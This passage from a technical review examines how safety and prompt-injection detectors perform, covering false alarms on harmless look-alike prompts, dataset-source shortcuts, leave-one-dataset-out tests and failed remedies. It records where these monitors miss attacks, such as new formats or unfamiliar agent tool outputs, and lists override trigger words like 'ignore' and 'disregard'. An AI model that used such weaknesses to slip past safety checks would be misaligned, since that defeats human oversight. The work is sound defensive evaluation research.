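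Those prompts come from XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues designed to test whether language models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. It contains 250 safe prompts in ten types, including homonyms, figurative language and historical events, and 200 unsafe prompts that reuse the same alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?" is not. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and always tested them on a type of prompt absent from the training data, together with its unsafe counterpart. The probes' average AUC was between 0.878 and 0.931. The best text-only classifier, which counted sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.728.

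The probes therefore picked up information that simple counts missed, though that information may not have been intent. A language model has learned from its training text that some words are related, so a probe can extend an association to related words that were not in the probe's own training prompts, which a classifier trained from scratch on a few hundred prompts cannot do.

The advantage also shrank on other data. Tsatsos trained the same kinds of classifier on all of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, which contains 1,319 harmful-sounding prompts that the benchmark's moderation process judged safe and 655 prompts that it judged toxic. The probes had AUCs between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text-only classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the safe but harmful-sounding prompts and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Some of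 these false alarms may be labelling errors in OR-Bench, whose labels Tsatsos does not treat as ground truth. Even so, the gap between the two rates suggests that sounding harmful in itself raises a prompt's score.

### Harmless content in the form of an attack

Replacing the harmful content of a prompt while keeping its sentence form is a more direct test of what a probe uses. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite four malicious datasets in this way, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original malicious prompts, with either Alpaca or Dolly as the benign examples. Across three language models, the probes labelled only 8% to 37% of the harmless rewritten prompts as benign.

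Wang and colleagues explain this result inconsistently. They predict that a classifier that understands harm would show "significantly reduced performance" on the rewritten prompts, and they write in a caption that the probes "maintain high accuracy" on them, although the figures are low. Both statements would make sense only if a rewritten prompt still counted as malicious, in which case low accuracy would mean that the probes had correctly noticed the change. The figures are more plausibly the share of rewritten prompts that the probes labelled benign, because a later table repeats some of the same numbers, and there Wang and colleagues treat "benign" as the correct label for another set of harmless rewrites.

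The test probably also includes rewritten versions of the probes' own training prompts. Its HarmBench percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which fits the full set of 200 prompts. If Wang and colleagues had rewritten only the fifth they held out for testing, there would be 40 prompts and the percentages would be multiples of 2.5. If they rewrote all 200, most of the rewritten prompts would be close copies of prompts the probe had learned to label malicious. A probe with more dimensions than training prompts can fit prompts individually. A prompt with one word replaced might therefore keep its old label because its vector lies close to a particular training example, even if the probe does not rely on sentence form in general.

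Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o rephrase the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, changing the sentence structure but keeping the meaning. The share labelled benign rose to between 82.7% and 100%. For the Llama probe on AdvBench, for example, it rose from 20.6% to 96.0%. If GPT-4o preserved the meaning, the labels must have changed because of the form of the text.

This is good evidence that form matters, but not that content doesn't. The three sets of prompts cover only three of the four combinations of form and content:

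| | Original form | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Labelled malicious | Not tested |
| Harmless content | Mostly labelled malicious | Mostly labelled benign |

A probe that used only form would label rephrased harmful prompts benign, while one that flagged either suspicious form or suspicious content would label them malicious. The other three results would be the same for both probes. The low recall on unseen collections suggests that harmful content in an unfamiliar form often goes undetected, but those collections also differ from the training data in topic and source.

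The use of GPT-4o adds further uncertainty because Wang and colleagues report no human check that its rewritten prompts were harmless and sensible, or that its rephrased prompts kept their meaning. Their instructions asked GPT-4o to choose words that resembled the harmful ones, and gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". Some test prompts may therefore be nonsense, and a probe's output could reflect their unfamiliarity rather than whether they are harmful. Rephrasing may also have made the prompts more like those in Alpaca, whose instructions a language model wrote. If so, the probes responded partly to the style of machine-written text.

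Wang and colleagues argue that the language models themselves understand harmfulness. When asked directly whether a prompt was malicious, three of the models answered correctly for 99.8% to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca and Dolly and for 96.5% to 99.8% of those in AdvBench and HarmBench. This accuracy is higher than the probes' recall on unseen collections, and the result agrees with Yoo and Skapars's finding on deception that hidden states can contain information a probe fails to use. But Wang and colleagues did not ask the models the same question about the harmless rewrites or the XSTest prompts, where alarming words or attack-like form would have conflicted with intent.

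### Trigger words in harmless prompts

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of trigger words on the safe half of XSTest, where the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the prompts. They attribute these errors to words such as "kill", but they do not break the range down by model, training data or type of prompt, or report results for the unsafe half. XSTest also consists mostly of questions. If some of the probes had learned from BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions to associate questions with malice, they might have flagged "How can I stop a Python process?" as readily as the same question with "kill". Replacing only the alarming word in each prompt would show how much that word contributes.

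In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) had already examined trigger words in prompt-injection detectors, most of which are encoders. They ranked words by frequency separately in injections and in ordinary prompts, and selected those that ranked much higher in the injections. A language model and three human reviewers removed words that had no particular connection with attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining words, and people reviewed the results. The resulting test, NotInject, has 339 prompts, with 113 for each number of trigger words.

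All four open injection detectors in Li and Liu's comparison, including Protect AI's detector and Meta's first Prompt Guard, scored below 60% on NotInject. Every prompt in NotInject is benign, so each detector wrongly flagged more than 40% of them. Li and Liu note that these scores are close to random guessing. Because a detector that flagged nothing would score 100%, they also measured accuracy on attacks and on ordinary benign prompts. The commercial detector Lakera Guard and Meta's Llama Guard 3 did much better on NotInject but recognised fewer of the attacks.

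More recent figures have the same limitation. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports false-positive rates on NotInject for several guard models. Llama Guard 4 had no false positives on prompts with one or two trigger words and a rate of 2.7% on prompts with three. The Granite guard's rate rose from 1.8% with one word to 10.6% with three, or from 2 prompts to 12. The increase is consistent with sensitivity to trigger words, although GPT-4o-mini may also have written less natural sentences when it had to include more of them. The low rates do not show that these models have overcome the problem, because words typical of injections, such as "ignore", do not necessarily trigger a guard that looks for harmful content. XSTest's words would be more relevant.

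Li and Liu also looked for the cause in the attention weights of Protect AI's detector, which control how much information the network takes from each token. When the detector wrongly flagged a harmless question about ignoring a warning in computer code, the weights were very high for "ignore". Attention does not by itself establish how a word affects the label. Li and Liu got more convincing evidence from a simpler test, in which they submitted every token in the vocabulary on its own to a detector they had trained. The detector labelled some of these tokens as attacks. A single token contains no instruction, so its identity must have been enough for the label, at least when there was no other text.

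### PIDS-Bench

Shire and Kim built PIDS-Bench to measure missed attacks and false alarms together. Its main corpus has 35,000 prompts, of which 27,093 are for training, 3,989 for choosing thresholds and 3,918 for testing. All variants of a prompt go into the same split, so a detector cannot score well on the test by recognising paraphrases of training examples.

The benchmark also has 1,472 hard-benign prompts, which are harmless but share vocabulary or form with attacks. Shire and Kim selected 872 of them, which they call externally sourced, from three public collections, keeping text about security, system prompts or model behaviour. People wrote the other 600 under Shire and Kim's guidelines to resemble attacks more closely, in eight categories such as security education, role-play and technical documentation. To check the labels, two annotators independently reviewed 200 hard-benign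 prompts and agreed on whether 199 of them were benign, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain high false-positive rates.

In a further test, Shire and Kim reformatted 333 of the hard-benign prompts in three ways. They put each prompt inside JSON (a common data format), surrounded it with other text, or added a prefix that resembled a system prompt. The table shows the main results for three detectors they trained on PIDS-Bench and four they used as published. The last three columns give false-positive rates.

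| Detector | F1 on ordinary test | External hard-benign | Authored hard-benign | Changed format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PIDS-Bench | | | | |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% | 78.3% |
| Weighted word counts | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% | 79.2% |
| Used as published | | | | |
| Protect AI's detector | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% | 45.3% |
| deepset's DeBERTa detector | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% | 100% |
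| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% | 22.2% |

The fine-tuned DeBERTa encoder also had an AUC of 0.998 and flagged only 1.2% of the benign prompts in the ordinary test. The AUC and F1 are consistent with the high rates on hard-benign prompts because the ordinary test did not include such prompts. The false-positive rate of 81% after format changes is harder to interpret, because the original prompts were already hard-benign and DeBERTa flagged 38% of that set before any change. If the 333 prompts were typical of the set, the increase was about 43 percentage points. Adding the prefix produced the highest rate, 92%, but Shire and Kim did not have annotators confirm that prompts with this prefix were still clearly benign.

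The table does not give good support to their suggestion that training specifically on injections makes a detector more likely to flag harmless prompts about security. They base it on Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard, which flagged fewer of these prompts. But Protect AI's detector is trained on injections and has the lowest false-positive rate on externally sourced prompts. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard also caught only 37% and 42% of the attacks in the ordinary test, so their low false-positive rates may partly be because they flag few prompts of any kind.

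The results for Protect AI's detector show how much a false-positive rate depends on who wrote the prompts. The detector flagged 41% of the authored prompts and a similar or higher share of NotInject, both of which were written to contain suspicious features. Its false-positive rate on prompts from public collections was about a fifth as high.

### Whether a different threshold would help

A high false-positive rate could mean that the threshold is too low, so Shire and Kim swept the threshold from 0 to 1 for their own three detectors. None of the detectors reached both an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test and a false-positive rate of 10% or less on the externally sourced prompts at any threshold. Among thresholds that met the F1 requirement, the lowest average false-positive rates were 22.6% for DeBERTa, 27.7% for DistilBERT and 24.1% for the word-count classifier. None of the five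 training runs of either encoder met both requirements.

Many of the errors were far from the threshold. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32.1% of all hard-benign prompts an attack probability of at least 0.9, and 62.8% a probability of at most 0.1. A stricter threshold can still reduce false positives if the developer accepts a recall below 90.5%, the minimum for an F1 of 0.95 even with perfect precision. Shire and Kim's conclusion that no threshold can recover the high-scoring prompts is therefore too strong. In their analysis, DistilBERT could reduce its false-positive rate on the whole hard-benign set to 5% while still catching 78.9% of attacks. They set this threshold using the labels of the test prompts, so a developer would probably do worse in practice.

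The evidence indicates that these detectors cannot combine high recall with few false alarms on this kind of prompt. They score many harmless prompts higher than a substantial share of the attacks, and adjusting the threshold does not change that order.

### Vocabulary as an explanation

Shire and Kim propose that the detectors learned words and sentence forms that are common in attacks but also occur in legitimate discussions of security. One of their arguments relies on a keyword matcher, which flags any prompt that contains a pattern on a fixed list, such as a phrase for overriding instructions. The matcher flagged 337 of the 1,472 hard-benign prompts (23%), although it flagged almost nothing in the ordinary test. They infer that security vocabulary itself causes false alarms.

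This follows for the matcher, which uses nothing else, but much less clearly for the trained detectors. DeBERTa flagged about 563 hard-benign prompts on average. Shire and Kim do not report how many of these the matcher also flagged, but even if all 337 of the matcher's errors were among them, about 226 (40%) would contain no pattern on the list. The matcher also caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test. Its patterns were more common in the hard-benign prompts than in the attacks, so a detector that recognises 98% or more of the attacks can't be relying mainly on those patterns, though it could rely on other words.

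The word-count classifier provides better evidence because its weights can be inspected. Apart from very common words, the words weighted most heavily towards "attack" included "tool", "internal", "disregard", "system" and "instructions". Terms for overriding instructions appeared in 22.7% of the externally sourced prompts, and terms for systems, tools or context in 39.2%. A request for help writing an attack-resistant system prompt received an attack probability of 0.85. This classifier certainly relies on vocabulary, because word counts are its only input.

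DeBERTa and DistilBERT may have learned surface wording in place of harmful intent, but this remains a hypothesis. Shire and Kim acknowledge that they did not examine the encoders' representations or measure which words influenced their scores. Their results do show that sentence form matters in some way. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the externally sourced prompts that contained an explicit instruction, such as a request to play a character, but 24.7% of those without one. The gap persisted within a single source, so differences between collections cannot fully explain it.

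The way Shire and Kim prepared the training data may have introduced another cue. GPT-4o-mini rewrote every benign training prompt that came from a public collection, whereas 664 of the 872 externally sourced test prompts come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, and keep the users' original wording. If unpolished text was more common among the training attacks than among the benign prompts, a detector could have learned to associate it with attacks. DeBERTa's false-positive rate was 37.0% for LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contributed no training prompts, compared with 18.3% for OpenAssistant and 4.7% for Dolly, which both contributed paraphrased ones. This explanation is also untested, but a simple test would be to have GPT-4o-mini rewrite the externally sourced prompts without changing their meaning.

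### Training on harmless look-alikes

Hard-negative augmentation adds harmless prompts that look like attacks to the training data of a detector that has never seen any. Li and Liu took the tokens that their detector had wrongly flagged and had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts containing random combinations of them. After retraining with these prompts, the detector averaged more than 83% accuracy over the tests of attacks, ordinary benign prompts and NotInject. However, GPT-4o-mini also wrote the NotInject prompts, from the same instructions, so the detector might have learned to recognise that model's way of fitting suspicious words into a harmless sentence.

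PIDS-Bench separates this kind of improvement from a more general one. Shire and Kim added 419 authored hard-benign prompts to the training data, about 1.5% of its original size, and made sure none appeared in the tests. They then retrained both encoders five times.

| False-positive rate | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authored hard-benign | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
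| External hard-benign | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| All hard-benign | 38.3% | 18.4% | 47.0% | 23.6% |

Errors on the authored prompts almost disappeared, but most errors on the externally sourced prompts remained. DistilBERT's reduction on the external prompts was not statistically significant across the five training runs. An evaluator who saw only the combined figure, in which false alarms fell by half, might expect a similar improvement in use. F1 on the ordinary test hardly changed, so an evaluator could not have used it to detect the improvement or its limits.

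The number of added prompts does not seem to be the obstacle, since the rate on external prompts showed no consistent trend with 100, 200, 300 or 419 of them. More prompts of the same kind can teach a detector that this kind is harmless without changing how it treats other text. Shire and Kim did not try adding hard-benign prompts from public collections, so their experiment does not show whether augmentation works when the added examples resemble the test prompts.

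Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, constructed their additional examples more systematically. They trained probes to detect injections in the tool outputs that an agent reads, such as e-mails and files, using six open models in simulated applications. In the usual training data, the benign examples are other moments of the same attacked conversations, so attacks differ from them in position and text length as well as content. A classifier given only seven numbers describing position and length had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test. Like the naive Bayes scores, this implies that the test is too easy to show what a probe has learned.

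For each attack of one common format, Kale and Vishwanath added a clean twin, the same moment of the same task without the injection. They also added a look-alike, which keeps the formatting but replaces the attacker's request with a harmless notice. They included attacks without this formatting too, so that it would not predict the label. The classifier itself stayed the same. In applications it had seen in training, the median share of clean twins it flagged fell from 59% to 17%, and the share of look-alikes fell from 95% to 11%.

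Adding only one type of example mainly removed the cue that type was designed to remove, much as the authored prompts did in PIDS-Bench. In a comparison at one fixed layer per probe, adding only clean twins reduced false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but on look-alikes only from 96% to 89%. Adding only look-alikes reduced false alarms on look-alikes to 12%, but left them at 37% on twins.

The improvement extended partly to a type of example absent from the training data. Kale and Vishwanath also tested harmless instructions addressed to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. With all the additions, the share wrongly flagged fell from 81% to 33%.

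In applications absent from training, false alarms were also low, at 6% of clean twins and 10% of look-alikes. However, the probes' scores were generally lower there, and at the default threshold the share of unformatted attacks they flagged fell from 89% to 58%. The probes ranked attacks against their clean twins about as well as before (median AUC 0.92, compared with 0.91), so the false-alarm rate was lower partly because they flagged fewer inputs of every kind. Detection of attacks in new applications varied between language models and depended on how Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold.

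## Dataset identity as a shortcut, and the leave-one-dataset-out test

Besides wording, a classifier can use a prompt's source dataset as a proxy for intent. Developers usually train classifiers on a pool of public datasets, each with its own layout, topics and style. Many of these datasets contain only malicious prompts or only benign ones, because researchers tend to collect attacks and ordinary requests separately. For prompts from these datasets, any feature that identifies the dataset also reveals the label.

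Some training sets contain only datasets of this kind. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which proposes a fast prompt filter, takes its 13,000 harmful training prompts from one dataset and its 13,000 benign ones from another. *SafeThinker* (2026) trains a safety classifier on two benign datasets and one harmful one.

Fomin studied the problem on a more varied benchmark of 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. For testing, he merged two datasets of password-extraction attempts, which left six wholly malicious datasets, five wholly benign ones and six with both classes. Given the published dataset sizes, a program that scored each prompt only by the share of malicious prompts in its dataset would still label about 90% of the prompts correctly and have an AUC of about 0.974.

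Data preparation can make the source even easier to recognise. All the password-extraction prompts in this benchmark contain the same system prompt and secret word. The prompts from InjecAgent, a dataset of injections in tool outputs, include descriptions of software tools, and none of the wholly benign datasets consists of tool conversations.

### The protocol

The leave-one-dataset-out test makes the source useless as a direct cue, because the classifier has never seen the source of the test prompts. It comes from research on domain generalisation, which studies how well models transfer to new kinds of data. Fomin applied it to whole datasets of prompts in these steps:

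1. Run every prompt through the language model and store the resulting vector with the prompt's label and dataset.
2. Set one dataset aside and train a logistic regression on the vectors from all the others.
3. Score the prompts in the dataset set aside, and calculate the accuracy at a threshold of 0.5.
4. Repeat with each of the other datasets set aside in turn.
5. Pool all the held-out scores and calculate a single AUC.

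He compared the results with those from five-fold cross-validation, in which the same kind of classifier has almost always trained on other prompts from the same source as the test prompt.

A probe that flagged everything unfamiliar would score 100% on every held-out malicious dataset and 0% on every held-out benign one. An evaluator therefore has to hold out both benign and malicious datasets and consider the results together.

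The pooled AUC compares scores from 17 differently trained probes, so if one probe's scores are all rather low, the pooled AUC falls even if that probe ranks the prompts in its own test dataset perfectly. This effect probably contributes to the gap, since the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across held-out datasets. It does not explain the whole gap, because ranking within some datasets was also poor. AUC within a single held-out dataset ranged from 0.655 for BIPIA (injections in e-mails, code and tables) to 0.994 for SafeGuard (a mixed dataset of direct prompts).

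### Results by model and dataset

AUC fell on all four language models for which Fomin ran both tests.

| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with datasets held out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The last gap should be about 16.9 points according to the AUCs beside it. The discrepancy is too large to be rounding but too small to affect the conclusion. All four probes score almost perfectly in cross-validation, so those scores don't predict that the two Qwen probes will do much worse on new sources. With Llama-3.3-70B, the held-out AUC was 0.910, but Fomin did not run cross-validation on that model.

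For each of the six datasets with an official test split, the next table compares the Llama-3.1-8B probe's accuracy on that split with its accuracy when the whole dataset is kept out of training.

| Dataset | Official test split | Dataset held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
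| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little. For deepset, which has only 116 test prompts, the gap is about three prompts.

Jayavibhav has the largest gap, although about half of its prompts are malicious, so recognising the source would hardly help. Fomin also reports an accuracy gap of 12.5 points for the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, and concludes that wholly malicious or wholly benign datasets do not cause the gap. This argument would be weak if those datasets were still in the training data, because shortcuts learned from them could mislead the probe on a mixed dataset. However, his figures suggest that he removed them, because the gap rises to 41.1 points when BIPIA is included. That implies a gap of about 91 points on BIPIA alone, whereas the main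 result for BIPIA, an accuracy of 63.1%, would allow a gap of at most 37 points.

Only part of the gap can therefore come from the probe recognising the dataset. Training on a dataset also teaches the probe what the dataset's creators count as an attack, and some attacks occur in only one dataset. Without that knowledge, the probe is less accurate on the held-out dataset even if it uses no shortcuts.

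Datasets with the same type of attack can also give very different results. With the Llama-3.1-8B probe, recall was 90.8% on AdvBench but 42.8% on HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests. To test whether training on related datasets helps, Fomin held out entire categories of attack. Accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when both were left out of training. For jailbreaks and for injections in outside text, accuracy fell by at most one point, so training on another dataset with the same type of attack seems to have helped the probe little in those categories.

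Recall on InjecAgent depended heavily on the model. It was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with Qwen-3.5-2B. With the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, it was 28.7% at one layer and 64.8% at another. InjecAgent contains no benign prompts, so neither extreme shows how well a probe detects injections. A probe would have a recall of 100% if it flagged every conversation involving tools and 0% if it flagged none. The benign training sources contain no such conversations, so which side of the boundary they fall on may be largely accidental.

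### Source information in the hidden states

Fomin trained another logistic regression to predict which dataset each prompt came from. It used the same last-layer vectors from Llama-3.1-8B as the safety probe and was right for 89.1% of prompts, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset.

He obtained a higher accuracy, 96.6%, from the features of a sparse autoencoder. The hidden vector in this model has 4,096 numbers, and each usually reflects several unrelated properties of the text. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the vector as a much longer list, here of 131,072 numbers called features. Only about 47 features are active for a typical token, and each feature ideally corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as role-play or text in a foreign language. Researchers can guess what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most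 strongly.

Datasets that are more alike also contain information about their source. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes a linear probe on the Qwen2.5-7B language model that predicted which of three collections of chatbot conversations a text came from. After the researchers hid the chatbots' replies and removed dataset-specific markers, the probe was still right 72.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

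However, the presence of this information does not show that a safety probe uses it. Even a perfect harm detector would help identify the source, since it would distinguish AdvBench from any collection of ordinary requests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined defences, provides more direct evidence from a probe trained to detect harm. The probe, on an early layer of a language model, separated two harmless collections of text better than it separated harmful from harmless prompts. Its score must therefore have depended partly on the source or on something closely related to it.

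### Retention of feature weights

Fomin looked for shortcuts by checking which sparse-autoencoder features lose their weight in the classifier when a dataset is missing. If w_j is the weight of feature j after training on all the datasets and w_j^(−i) is its weight after training without dataset i, the retention score is

r_j = min_i w_j^(−i) / w_j.

A feature whose weight never falls has a score of 1 or more. A score near 0 means the feature loses nearly all its weight when one particular dataset is left out. If the weight changes sign, the ratio is negative. The following example uses invented weights for two features and three datasets.

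| Training data | Weight of feature 1 | Weight of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All datasets | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Without A | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Without B | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Without C | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Retention score | 0.9 | 0.15 |

Fomin classifies a feature as a shortcut if its score is below 0.5, which would flag feature 2. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, he flags 14 (28%) for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. For the Llama model, the share would be 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. The share also depends on how many features he considers. At a cut-off of 0.5, it ranges from 25% of the top 20 to 43% of the top 200.

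He divides the 14 features into eight that hardly distinguish malicious from benign prompts and six that distinguish them well in the full benchmark but still lose their weight. The six matter because a simple comparison of how often each feature is active in each class would miss them. But this division also depends on a cut-off, and the second group would contain 11 features or just one at other values he tried.

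A low retention score shows that a feature's weight depends on one dataset, but not that the feature is a shortcut. Suppose feature 2 responds to requests for a secret password, and only dataset B contains such requests. Without B, there would be no evidence that the feature is useful, although the feature may identify a real type of attack. Conversely, a shortcut shared by many datasets would have a high score. For example, if attacks in most datasets were longer than the benign prompts, a feature for length would keep its weight whichever dataset was removed.

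### Removing the suspected shortcuts

If the flagged features caused the gap, removing them should improve performance on new sources. Fomin removed all 14 from the Llama-3.1-8B classifier, and the average AUC on held-out mixed datasets changed from 0.867 to 0.866. (He calls this the pooled AUC in his discussion, but the appendix shows that it is an average over datasets.) Among the individual datasets, deepset gained 2.8 points and Jayavibhav lost 2.4.

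Fomin explains that other features compensate for the missing ones, and he does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because the 14 features are a tiny part of the 131,072 and information about the source may be spread over many others. The result is evidence against the simpler explanation that a few identifiable features cause the gap.

In his second test, he found the 16 directions in the hidden vectors that were most useful for identifying the source dataset, removed them from every vector, and repeated the leave-one-dataset-out test. Overall accuracy fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points on average. The effects on individual datasets were much larger. Recall rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, which contains injections in e-mails, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

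The safety classifier's weight vector also overlaps with the removed directions, which contain 9.2% of its squared length, compared with 0.4% for random directions. Fomin suggests that source and safety information are partly entangled, and that a successful remedy would probably have to separate them. But some overlap would occur even if the safety classifier used no shortcuts, because when most datasets contain a single class, the directions that distinguish datasets must include some that distinguish malicious from benign prompts. Removing them could therefore damage a sound classifier too. Fomin also does not report testing whether a dataset classifier trained after the removal could still identify a prompt's source, so some source information may have remained.

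### Standard remedies

The removal of directions is one of seven remedies that Fomin tried. He tested six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | Change in held-out accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, so that a second classifier cannot name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions | −1.75 |
| Giving prompts from smaller datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, with less extreme weights | −0.5 |
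| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Removing 22 flagged features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

One of the seven remedies was hardly new, because the original probe already balanced the two classes. Fomin compares these changes in accuracy with the 8.4-point gap in AUC, a different measure, but the changes are still far too small to close the accuracy gaps in the earlier table. Adversarial training gave unstable results. It raised accuracy on BIPIA by 13 points but lowered it on Mosscap by nine, and Fomin acknowledges that he did not search exhaustively for better settings.

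All seven remedies leave the prompts unchanged. A developer could instead add benign prompts to the attack-only datasets, so that the source no longer reveals the label. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) does this for a collection of attack e-mails, using a language model to rewrite 272 e-mails without the injection while keeping the surrounding content. This removes the original shortcut but may create another, because the language model's style now appears only in the benign half. The clean twins that Kale and Vishwanath added to their training data avoid this problem, since each is the same moment of the same task without the attack.

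### Comparison with released detectors

Fomin also compared his Llama-3.1-8B probe with existing detectors. He has a commercial interest in the subject because he works for Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents. In each comparison, he set the probe's threshold to match the other detector's false-positive rate on the wholly benign datasets. The probe's scores came from the leave-one-dataset-out test. The table shows the share of each type of attack that each detector caught. "Llama as judge" means asking Llama-3.1-8B directly whether a prompt is safe.

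| Detector | False-positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Injections in outside text | Extraction attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Llama as judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
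| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

Fomin claims that, at matched false-positive rates, probes outperform all three alternatives on injections in outside text and on attacks against agents that use tools. The table contradicts the claim about injections for Prompt Guard 2, which caught 37.3% of them while the probe caught 20.5%. At that strict setting, the probe did better than Prompt Guard 2 only on harmful requests, which Prompt Guard 2 is not designed to flag. The evidence for the claim about agents comes from InjecAgent, where a detector can get a perfect score by flagging every tool conversation. Fomin did not test Prompt Guard 2 or Llama Guard on InjecAgent because they could not process its tool descriptions.

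The probe did clearly better than Llama Guard 3 on every type except harmful requests, which Llama Guard is designed to detect. Its advantage over the judge depends partly on the judge's instructions. In a smaller test, when Fomin gave the judge three examples, it detected 46.0% of injections in outside text at a false-positive rate of 3.5%, compared with 68.2% at 3.4% for the probe. A different instruction raised the judge's recall to 93.0%, but with a false-positive rate of 18.9%.

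He tested the detectors from Protect AI and deepset only at their default thresholds. Protect AI's detector flagged 4.2% of benign prompts and caught 8.0% of the injections in outside text. The deepset detector caught nearly all of those injections but flagged 82.4% of benign prompts.

Even a matched false-positive rate depends on the benign prompts used to set the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, Fomin's probe flagged 0.4% of prompts from Dolly but 17.4% of e-mails from Enron. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of a linear probe on Llama 2 to flag 5% of Dolly prompts. The same threshold flagged 19.8% of the benign prompts in ToxicChat, which come from real chatbot users. The rates in the table are therefore useful for comparing detectors on these five datasets, but an operator should not expect the same rates in use.

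### Evidence from other teams

*Latent Undertow* (2026) is the closest repetition of the test, but it is not independent, because Fomin is also a co-author. It used 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts, and found that accuracy varied far more with the choice of held-out dataset than with the design of the probe. The standard deviation was 25 to 30 percentage points between datasets, compared with about one point between the folds of an ordinary cross-validation.

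Outside Fomin's group, Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, ran a leave-one-dataset-out test on their own company's detector with 16 benchmarks. The detector performed well below its average on one of them, ILION-Bench, and they attribute this to the benchmark's role-play format. It also did relatively badly on ILION-Bench in ordinary cross-validation, with an F1 of 74.6% compared with 97.4% overall, so the low held-out result may reflect the dataset's difficulty as well as its unfamiliarity.

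Other teams have tested transfer without repeating the full procedure. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports results for detectors trained on one dataset and tested on three others. A conventional classifier trained on TomGibbs had an average false-positive rate of 47.3%. The paper's proposed method reduced this to 32.6% but raised the share of missed attacks from 16.7% to 26.1%. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the threshold of each of three released detectors to the value that gave 1% false positives on deepset's benign prompts. The share of attacks missed at these thresholds ranged from 1% to 97%, depending on the detector and the type of attack.

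In the most informative independent study, *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 released detectors on BIPIA and on tool outputs from two simulated agent environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench. For each benchmark, Liu set every detector's threshold to give 1% false positives. The detectors' rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were unrelated, with a Kendall correlation of 0.01, where 1 means identical order. PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA, catching 95.1% of injections, but caught only 2.1% on AgentDojo.

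Liu then searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. None of the attacks in his BIPIA test were among them, but the test inputs had the same format and came from the same generator. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, though only as short prompts. When Liu placed these 62 instructions in τ-bench tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of the others. Training on the text of an attack apparently did not help when the surrounding format was new. The comparison includes only nine attacks that were not in the training data, so it could easily miss a modest benefit.

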